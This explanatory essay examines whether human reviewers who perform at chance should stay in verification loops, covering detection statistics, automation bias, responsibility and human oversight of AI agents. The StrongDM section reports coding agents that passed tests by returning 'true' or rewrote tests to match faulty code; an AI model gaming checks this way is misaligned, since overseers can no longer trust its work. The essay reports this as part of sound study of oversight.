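# When to remove human reviewers who can no longer tell good from bad

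## Verification loops and what performing at chance means

In a verification loop, a person or a machine checks an item and approves or rejects it before anyone relies on it. The reviewer is the person in the loop who judges individual items. A machine checker is an automated verifier that does the same job, such as a trained detector, a language model or a suite of software tests. Banks, publishers, hospitals and software companies all run such loops, and many of them treat the human reviewer as the safeguard that makes the rest of the process acceptable. On some tasks, such as telling certain faked media from genuine recordings, people now do little better than guessing, while machine checkers have improved. People disagree about whether the reviewer should then stay, and in what role.

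When a bank opens accounts over video, an employee compares the applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document and decides whether the applicant is a real person and the document's owner. A bad item is an impostor, possibly one using a synthetic face. Accepting an impostor gives a fraudster an account, while rejecting an honest applicant loses the bank a customer and hurts the applicant, who may have no other way to prove who they are.

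An editor at a magazine that takes only human-written work reads each submission and rejects any that a language model seems to have written. The editor seldom learns whether a rejection was correct, because writers do not usually admit to using a model and mistaken rejections look the same to the editor as correct ones.

At a software company, an engineer must approve each change before it joins the main program. A bad item is a change with a defect or a security hole. Automated tests run first, so the engineer usually sees the test results alongside the change. The company can often reverse a bad change within minutes of noticing it, though an attacker may notice it before the company does.

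### In, on and out of the loop

The bank employee, the editor and the engineer are in the loop because nothing goes through until they approve it. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the part a human plays. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop picks targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input. In ordinary checking, a person in the loop approves each item, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person out of the loop takes no part in decisions while the system runs.

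*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal distinction. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. One can tell which applies by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A clerk who must approve a payment before it leaves the bank is in the loop, while a clerk who has ten minutes to veto a payment before it leaves automatically is on the loop. On this account, a mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop, however routine it has become.

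Giving a person a place in the loop doesn't ensure that they have any effect there. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, holds that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. Human Rights Watch had earlier made a similar distinction for weapons, counting some on-the-loop systems as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

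*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs of each arrangement. Approving every item gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. On-the-loop supervision keeps the process fast but depends on vigilance, which fades. The paper also describes people "over" the loop, who set objectives and review aggregate results. This scales well, but they see harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux also class rule-setting and periodic review as on the loop, since both can correct the process. However, neither can change the decision on the current item, so a rule-setter is out of the loop for that item.

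Large organisations often have several of these roles at once. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides an AI tool's wrong output, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many cases, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups. Only the radiologist is a reviewer in the sense used above.

Humans still usually approve each item. Nearly all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected people to move to being on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

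### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the reviewer flags. Both are needed because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything. What the two rates mean in practice also depends on the base rate, which is the share of incoming items that are bad, regardless of who reviews them.

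A reviewer performs at chance when they flag good and bad items at the same rate. Their verdict then carries no information, because an item they flag is no more likely to be bad than one they don't.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, combines the two rates into one number. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea behind it. Each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad items tend to look more suspicious than good ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some personal threshold. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average bad item and the average good item on this scale of suspicion. Its formula is

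d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. A d' of zero means the reviewer cannot tell bad from good, and larger values mean the reviewer separates the two better.

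In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the catch rate is 93.3% and the false-alarm rate is 30.9%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag items and raises the threshold by one standard deviation, the catch rate drops to 69.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. d' is still 2 because the reviewer's ability to tell the items apart hasn't changed.

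In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement puzzled the profession until researchers found that part of it came from radiologists using different thresholds. Radiologists then learned to review all the images with a low threshold, and the suspicious ones again with a high threshold.

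d' is independent of a reviewer's leaning only if suspicion follows bell curves of equal spread for good and bad items. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-spread assumption particularly doubtful. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite z value. When both rates are 0%, most researchers set d' to zero.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

That convention covers a reviewer who approves everything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are bad. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 without looking is right 980 times and can report 98% accuracy, but their catch rate, false-alarm rate and d' are all zero. The table compares this reviewer with four others given the same items.

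| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Accuracy when 2% of items are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 98.0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Flags nine items in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | 11.6% |
| Catches half, seldom raises a false alarm | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 97.0% |
| Catches most, raises more false alarms | 75% | 10% | 2.0 | 89.7% |

The reviewer who never looks has the highest accuracy. The coin-tosser and the reviewer who flags just 2% of the good items both catch half the bad ones, but only the coin-tosser is at chance. A 50% catch rate is chance performance only if the false-alarm rate is also 50%, so a report that people "catch only half" of some kind of fake doesn't show whether they can recognise it.

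The base rate also affects how often a flag is correct. The reviewer in the last row flags 15 of the 20 bad items and 98 of the 980 good ones, so only 15 of 113 flags, about 13%, are correct. If half of all items were bad, 88% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. Whether a flag is worth raising at a given base rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Weather forecasters faced this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines all 2,803 forecasts and reports that 96.6% were correct. Within two months of Finley's publication, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

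Finley's forecasts were nonetheless far better than that rule. Tornadoes occurred on 51 occasions and he forecast 28 of them, a catch rate of 55%. On the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, he raised 72 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 2.6%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate, which gives 0.52 for Finley and zero for a forecaster who never predicts a tornado. By the formula above, Finley's d' is about 2.1.

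### Different causes of the same score

People say "at chance" of reviewers who fail for quite different reasons, and a d' near zero does not distinguish between them.

Sometimes an item contains no evidence of its origin. If a language model writes a paragraph that a person could just as well have written, neither a trained editor nor a better detector can identify the source from the words alone. A checker has to look outside the item, for instance at the drafts of the text or at a signed record of where a video came from.

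In other cases the information exists but the person cannot see it. A synthetic face may have a regular pattern in its pixels that a detector picks up but people cannot see. If a machine checker separates the items well and people looking at the same items do not, then people either cannot perceive the difference or have not learned what to look for. Training might help in the second case.

Some reviewers are capable of telling good work from bad but do not look closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users of AI agents face one approval request after another and stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also cites work on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its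 tests. They could find many of the defects if they read the code closely.

Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because their threshold for rejecting an item rises, and remedies that work for this would fail if the inspectors had lost the ability to see the faults. An inspector whose threshold rises until they approve everything has a measured d' of zero, even though they can still see the faults.

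A machine's verdict can have a similar effect. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting errors into omissions, where people miss a problem because the machine missed it, and commissions, where they follow a machine's wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI product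 was fictitious, so the size of the fall may not carry over to a real clinic, but these radiologists could plainly do the task.

Reviewers who stop paying attention may also lose the ability to review. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators' skills decline as a system does more by itself, leaving them less prepared when the system fails.

### Lie detection, an older case

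People were failing at a similar checking task long before anyone could fake a video. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. In a typical study, about 41 people each judged 16 statements that lasted under a minute. Most studies used equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

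The judges were right about 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies (the catch rate) and mistook 39% of the truths for lies (the false-alarm rate), with a mean d' of 0.24. Over so many judgments, the difference from guessing is statistically significant, so the judges were not strictly at chance. But they got only about four more verdicts right per hundred than a coin flip would.

Seeing the speaker did little to help people tell lies from truth. People with only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those with only sound and 54.0% for those with both. Bond and DePaulo think that people match speakers against a stereotype of the liar, who fidgets and avoids eye contact. A nervous but honest person also fits this stereotype. Across the studies, speakers with a strong motive to be believed seemed less truthful than speakers without one, which is a problem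 for anyone who has to judge a defendant.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used four further meta-analyses to test two explanations for why people detect lies so badly. People may rely on the wrong signs, in which case better instruction could help. Or liars may give off few valid signs, in which case observers have little to find.

Courts still rely on people to judge credibility from demeanour. American judges instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand", and Bond and DePaulo note that US courts exclude both lie-detection technology and experts on deception. Australian courts refer to body language when they assess credibility, as Newswise's *Australian courts use body language to judge witness credibility* reports, although the country's High Court has acknowledged that such assessments are fallible. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025)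 want American courts to treat demeanour as an inherently risky kind of evidence, like a defendant's criminal history. They would keep the jury but add a new rule of evidence and new jury instructions.

### Three positions

When the reviewer in a verification loop does no better than chance, one position is to remove the reviewer and let machine checkers decide, because an uninformative verdict adds delay and false assurance. Another is to keep a person who answers for each decision, because anyone affected by a wrong one needs someone who can explain it, correct it and take the blame. A third is to have people stop reviewing single items and instead set the rules, audit samples of the results and hear appeals.

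## The case for removing reviewers who perform at chance

The argument for removal starts from a theorem about how a group should combine the verdicts of members who aren't equally good judges. The theorem appears in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984).

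### The voting-weight theorem

Suppose several judges each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same item, and each judge has a probability p of being right. The group will be right most often if it gives each judge a voting weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and follows the side with the larger total. With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94. At 60% the weight is 0.41, and at 50% it is zero.

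The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If an item is as likely to be good as bad, a judge who is right 95% of the time flags 95 of every 100 bad items and 5 of every 100 good ones, so a flag moves the odds that the item is bad from 1:1 to 19:1. If a second, independent judge is right 60% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and their disagreement divides them by 1.5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which is why the weights add up like votes. A judge at 50% multiplies the odds by 1, so the group would decide the same way without them. A judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight and is more useful than one at 50%, because the group can do the opposite of what they recommend.

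Weak judges can still improve a group. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the better members alone. With suitable weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the two better members decide whenever they agree and the other three break ties.

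A reviewer who performs at chance can't improve a majority vote the way a weak but better-than-chance reviewer can. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?* shows that adding two members to a group that votes by simple majority makes it more accurate if their combined weight exceeds that of the strongest existing member. For example, a single judge who is right 70% of the time (weight 0.85) gains from two colleagues who are right 65% and 60% of the time (combined weight 1.02), because the majority of the three is right 71.9% of the time. If a reviewer who performs at chance replaces the 60% colleague, the majority is right only 67.5% of the time, which is worse than the first judge alone.

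### What an overruling reviewer costs

Now suppose a machine checker is right on 95% of items, and a reviewer who performs at chance sees its verdicts and can overrule them. Because the reviewer can't tell good items from bad, they overrule correct and incorrect verdicts at the same rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

| Share of verdicts overruled | Correct verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected | Errors in total | Accuracy |
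|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |
| 2% | 19 | 1 | 68 | 93.2% |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 140 | 86.0% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 500 | 50.0% |

Each percentage point of the machine's verdicts that a reviewer performing at chance overrules lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. A reviewer who tosses a coin for every item overrules half the verdicts and brings the accuracy of the whole loop down to 50%. One who never overrules does no damage, but the organisation is paying for a review that changes nothing.

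Overruling the machine improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled verdicts were wrong. This is hard to achieve when the machine is wrong on one item in twenty. Even a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the machine's, would reduce accuracy by overruling it whenever they disagreed, because the machine is right in 68% of those cases. A reviewer who is at chance on average could still improve accuracy by overruling only in the kinds of case they judge well.

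Some organisations let the reviewer reject what the machine has approved but not the reverse, on the theory that a second check can only make things safer. But a reviewer who performs at chance does no better than rejecting half the approved items at random. If the machine correctly judges 95% of 1,000 bad items and 95% of 1,000 good ones, it wrongly approves 50 bad items. The reviewer catches 25 of those, which raises the catch rate from 95% to 97.5%, but also rejects 475 of the 950 good items that the machine approved, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 52.5%.

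### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that good and bad items are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally harmful, that each judge is as accurate on good items as on bad ones, that the group knows how accurate each judge is, and that the judges' errors are independent.

Uneven odds matter least here. Shapley and Grofman point out that if one answer is more likely or more desirable from the start, the group should require a larger weighted majority before choosing the other, but the weights stay the same, so a reviewer at chance still has a weight of zero. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption, since a group can easily estimate the base rate from data. The base rate is harder to estimate for someone like the magazine editor, who seldom learns which submissions a model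 wrote.

Shapley and Grofman also show that the formula can fail badly when voters' errors aren't independent. They imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 75% of the time, independently of each other. Each voter is then right half the time overall, so the formula gives all three a weight of zero. Yet their majority is right 56% of the time. The group would be right 62.5% of the time if it followed two-to-one majorities and did the opposite of any unanimous vote, since all three agree only when all three are wrong. So judges who are individually at chance can be informative together if their errors are linked in the right way.

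An organisation needs to know the machine's accuracy as well as the reviewer's. When accuracies are unknown, Berend and Kontorovich note, no decision rule is best in every case, and the group has to estimate them from past performance. Those estimates can be far off. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues on a model that looks for vulnerable code. The model's F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 68% on a widely used benchmark but about 3% once the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled samples. An organisation that had removed its reviewers because of the first figure would have had almost no checking left.

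### Delay and false assurance

A reviewer who never changes a verdict still takes time. At two minutes an item, reviewing 1,000 items takes about 33 hours, nearly a full working week, and people who submitted good items have to wait. In computer security the delay is also a risk, because an attacker can use a flaw until someone fixes it.

Supporters of removal also argue that a useless check weakens the useful ones around it. *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Darinor, makes this argument about AI agents that ask permission before doing anything risky. Review boards approve such products, and threat models (lists of what could go wrong and what prevents it) count the permission request as a safeguard. By the third day, users are approving requests by reflex. The post argues that the request is then only "a logging event with a button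 on it", yet the threat model still lists it as a safeguard. A user who stops reading the requests has disabled the control itself, which goes further than the single missed detection when an analyst ignores a noisy alarm.

The post describes a familiar pattern but doesn't measure it, and it gives no example of an organisation that dropped another safeguard because a reviewer was in place. Darinor would still keep human review, but only for actions that could do the most damage, and would have software enforce fixed limits everywhere else.

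Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, takes a similar view. In June 2026 he told The Register that "humans are not terribly consistent" and that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones. His argument for removing reviewers is that repeated approval makes them worse at a task they could do when they started.

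Brandwine would still use human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". For everything else, according to The Next Web's report on the same interview, Amazon uses fixed rules that forbid destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and further limits that depend on the task. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and for whom, and the person who deployed it is responsible if it causes an outage. This partly answers the objection that removing reviewers leaves nobody to blame, though the person blamed may have had no control over what the agent did.

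Amazon has also added human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after bad advice from an AI agent led to lost orders, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Those engineers read code professionally and see fewer items than someone clicking through an agent's requests, so the two policies don't necessarily conflict. But the company evidently thought that human review of single changes was worth paying for.

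### The verify-or-redo dilemma

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if reviewers never tired. The paper is about policing, where forces want language models to summarise evidence and draft assessments, and an officer to check the results.

Relins and Birks see less difficulty with older, single-purpose tools. Such a tool produces a score or a match with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether it makes sense given information the tool lacks, without repeating the tool's work. A language model that summarises a case file does the officer's own job. To find an error in the summary, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the summary wasn't needed, or work it out independently, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an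 organisation can't have both the full time savings and meaningful oversight.

The dilemma is strongest for omissions. An officer can check a quotation in a summary against the witness statement in a minute, but has to read the whole file to find out what the summary left out. The dilemma is much weaker for tasks in which checking is easier than doing. For example, people who couldn't have solved a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is correct.

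Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of language models, rather than keep the model and remove the officer, because nobody can yet say how accurate the models are on such open-ended work. They agree with supporters of removal that the reviewer provides little protection. But the case for removal also depends on having a machine checker whose performance somebody has measured, since removing the reviewer without one leaves the machine unchecked.

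### Security contests and software without reviewers

Some loops already run without a reviewer. The US military's research agency, DARPA, held its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and patch security flaws in open-source programs. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes these systems as fully autonomous. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second. Systems scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy.

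ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in the code across 63 challenges, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, while companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws. DARPA says the finalists found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. It also says they patched 68% of the flaws they found, but 43 is 80% of 54 and 68% of 63. In a later account, DARPA counts 70 planted flaws, which would lower the share found to 77%, and says finding and patching a flaw took 45 minutes on average.

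These systems did useful security work quickly and cheaply with nobody approving each step. The contest can't show whether a reviewer would have made the results better or worse, because no team could use one. The task also suited machines unusually well, because if an input crashes a program, the program has a fault, and nobody needs to judge whether it does. People came back into the process after the contest, when DARPA offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to find and fix flaws in important open-source software, and tracked how the teams dealt with the people who maintain it. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

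StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has gone further in its everyday work. In February 2026 its co-founder Justin McCarthy published the rules of a small internal team, which include "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications, and AI agents write and test the code until it passes. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the reason that, from late 2024, agents working for long stretches began to build on correct work instead of piling up errors. He doesn't argue that human reviewers perform at chance.

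Ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents sometimes passed a narrow test by writing code that just returned "true", and agents with access to the tests could rewrite them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios that describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code that the agents work on, so that the agents couldn't tailor their code to them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

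To run these scenarios at scale, the team uses working imitations of six outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. Agents built these too, largely from the services' public documentation. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, describes simulated employees asking for access to simulated systems in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*.

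Willison compares the held-out scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective, and StrongDM's version is expensive too. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, and Willison writes that the approach would interest him far less at about $20,000 a month. McCarthy gives no defect figures from before or after the rule, so StrongDM's experience shows that a company can work this way but not how safe the resulting software is. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use. Held-out scenarios should catch more than such tests, but language models write the code, build the imitations and judge the results, and they may miss the same defects.

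### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the most reliable machine checkers. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a formal language, so that a proof checker could test every logical step. The team finished in 2014 and published the work in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

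The referees were experts who performed far better than chance. They had more to check than they could finish, while the proof checker isn't limited by fatigue.

A proof checker verifies that a proof supports its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. The Kepler proof defines a packing as a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, that are at least 2 apart from each other. The theorem limits how many of these points fit inside a large sphere. If someone had typed 3 instead of 2, the points would have been further apart and the limit much easier to prove. The checker would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

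A subtler mistake is possible in formalizing the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces. Hilbert spaces are a type of Banach space, and mathematicians had found counterexamples among Banach spaces by the 1980s. If someone wrote "Banach" instead of "Hilbert" in the formal statement, one of those old results could pass as an answer to the original question. Checking for this takes someone who knows the subject, but they need to read only the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

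Software has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a commercial product's specification is much longer and vaguer than a theorem. Ghanem notes that checks on the code don't catch a mistake in the specification. If none of StrongDM's scenarios covers an employee leaving the company, the agents can satisfy them all with software that lets former staff keep their access. Ghanem would therefore keep people in charge of the specification, accountable for the outcome and able to halt the system, even where machines check every change.

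## The case for keeping a person who answers for each decision

People who want to keep the reviewer can accept every calculation in the previous section, because their argument is about responsibility. When a bank refuses someone an account, the applicant can ask who refused them and why, and the person who made the decision, and could have made a different one, owes them a reply. A machine checker can print an explanation, but it can't owe one, regret a mistake or apologise for it. If no person decided, the applicant has nobody to hold to account, and the refusal is more like a misfortune than a wrong. On this view, even if a machine is more accurate, nobody answers for the mistakes it still makes, and a society may reasonably accept some extra errors to avoid that.

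### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) gave the classic statement of this worry in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use the operating instructions to determine who meets this condition. For example, if a candle burns as expected and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

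When a machine learns while in use, it is harder to say who is responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for their actions. He also thinks society won't give them up, so nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harms they will cause.

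Having a reviewer approve each decision doesn't close the responsibility gap if the reviewer does no better than chance, because that reviewer fails Matthias's knowledge condition. In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias dismisses this kind of review as a "trivial solution". The system is meant for places without a specialist, and he writes that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it. That goes too far, since a bank may well want a machine that works alongside its staff. His other objection is harder to answer. A person can't supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over them, and a detector that picks up pixel patterns invisible to people has that advantage.

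Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, avoids this problem by separating answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think the driver callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck. He owes it to the parents to explain what happened, assure them that he had taken care and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they could not have foreseen it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but says the argument isn't conclusive.

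A bank employee who lets in an impostor seems to qualify. The account would not exist without the employee's approval, and keeping impostors out is the employee's job. But the driver's duty makes sense because careful driving prevents most accidents. If taking more care would not help the employee recognise a synthetic face, they probably have no duty to recognise one, though they may have a duty to follow the bank's procedure. Kiener also thinks that many people should usually answer for harm caused by AI, including engineers, testers and compliance officers. His account therefore supports having someone who answers, but not necessarily the reviewer. The manager who chose the machine checker can probably tell a defrauded customer more about what went wrong than the reviewer can.

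### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Answering for harm is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which. Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, so a lawmaker could knowingly accept a less accurate system to have a person fill one of them.

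The person's powers have to fit the role. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone whose job is to absorb liability may only need to be present. The table shows whether a reviewer who does no better than chance could fill each role.

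| Role | Purpose | Can a reviewer at chance fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Not for errors they can't see, but perhaps for other kinds |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Only if the breakdown shows in some other way |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Only by passing on the machine's reasons |
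| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Disputed |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Yes, but perhaps unfairly |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes |
| Warm body | Keep a human in work | Yes |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Yes |

A reviewer who does no better than chance on one question may be good at others, and so may still be able to correct some of a system's mistakes. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a system estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct the estimate, and could do so even if they read scans no better than chance.

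A reviewer who can't tell good from bad will find it harder to give useful reasons for a decision. A bank employee who can't recognise synthetic faces may say that an applicant's skin looked wrong, but they say this as often about real faces, so it doesn't explain why the bank should have refused anyone. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A reviewer might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if their reasons are poor, which gives an organisation a motive to keep one for appearances.

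A reviewer whose judgments are no better than chance can most easily fill roles that don't require a verdict. Requiring a person to approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading, but a timer would too. A person can help customers use a system without having power over its decisions. Keeping people in work benefits the workers, but Crootof and colleagues point out that protecting doctors' jobs isn't worthwhile if those doctors injure more patients. They add that professionals often present job protection as error correction, which makes the trade-off harder to discuss. Supporters of removal object to the stand-in role because it gives false assurance.

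### Whether answering for a decision makes people careful

People who favor keeping a reviewer also claim that reviewers look harder at a decision when they expect to answer for it. This is plausible for reviewers who have stopped looking for faults they could spot, but accountability can't help those who can't spot the faults even when they look hard.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on part of this claim. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to think about afterwards.

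People with only one action to choose from felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, and felt that they had known less and had less influence on what happened. Having two actions was enough to restore the sense of responsibility, and having four or six made no significant further difference. Participants could always reject every action on offer, but did so in less than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because doing nothing couldn't have saved the drone, which made rejecting a "pseudo-choice". A reviewer who can only confirm what the machine has decided may likewise not feel that the decision is theirs.

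Feeling responsible wasn't associated with better decisions. The group with one action made the best choices in the first nine situations because the AI had already picked the right action for them. The experiment also can't show whether expecting to explain a decision makes people more careful, since every group had to explain its reasoning.

### The claim to be heard and the power to refuse

A person affected by a decision may want a hearing from someone who can depart from the rule. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument from dignity. In the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone reduces them to their data, and involving a human shows respect in itself. This is hard to maintain when the reviewer does no better than chance, because an applicant hardly receives more respect when a human makes what amounts to a random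 decision about their account.

In the weak version, the human matters because of what they do, such as considering someone's circumstances or letting them contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues describe what happened without such a person in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud. It sent them questionnaires in mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations made without a human reviewer were wrong, compared with 44% when a reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference. Still, an official with no talent for recognising fraud in a database could have discovered that something was badly wrong by speaking to a few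 dozen of the accused.

But reviewers in a verification loop often don't speak to anyone. The bank employee compares two images, and the magazine editor reads a submission. A hearing could take place after a machine has rejected someone. Defenders can reply that this may be too late. Green (2021) gives them some support in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, noting that many people lack the knowledge or means to request a human review, and that the harm can continue while those who do request one wait. If a mistake would take away someone's income or freedom, there is a good case for hearing them before the decision is made.

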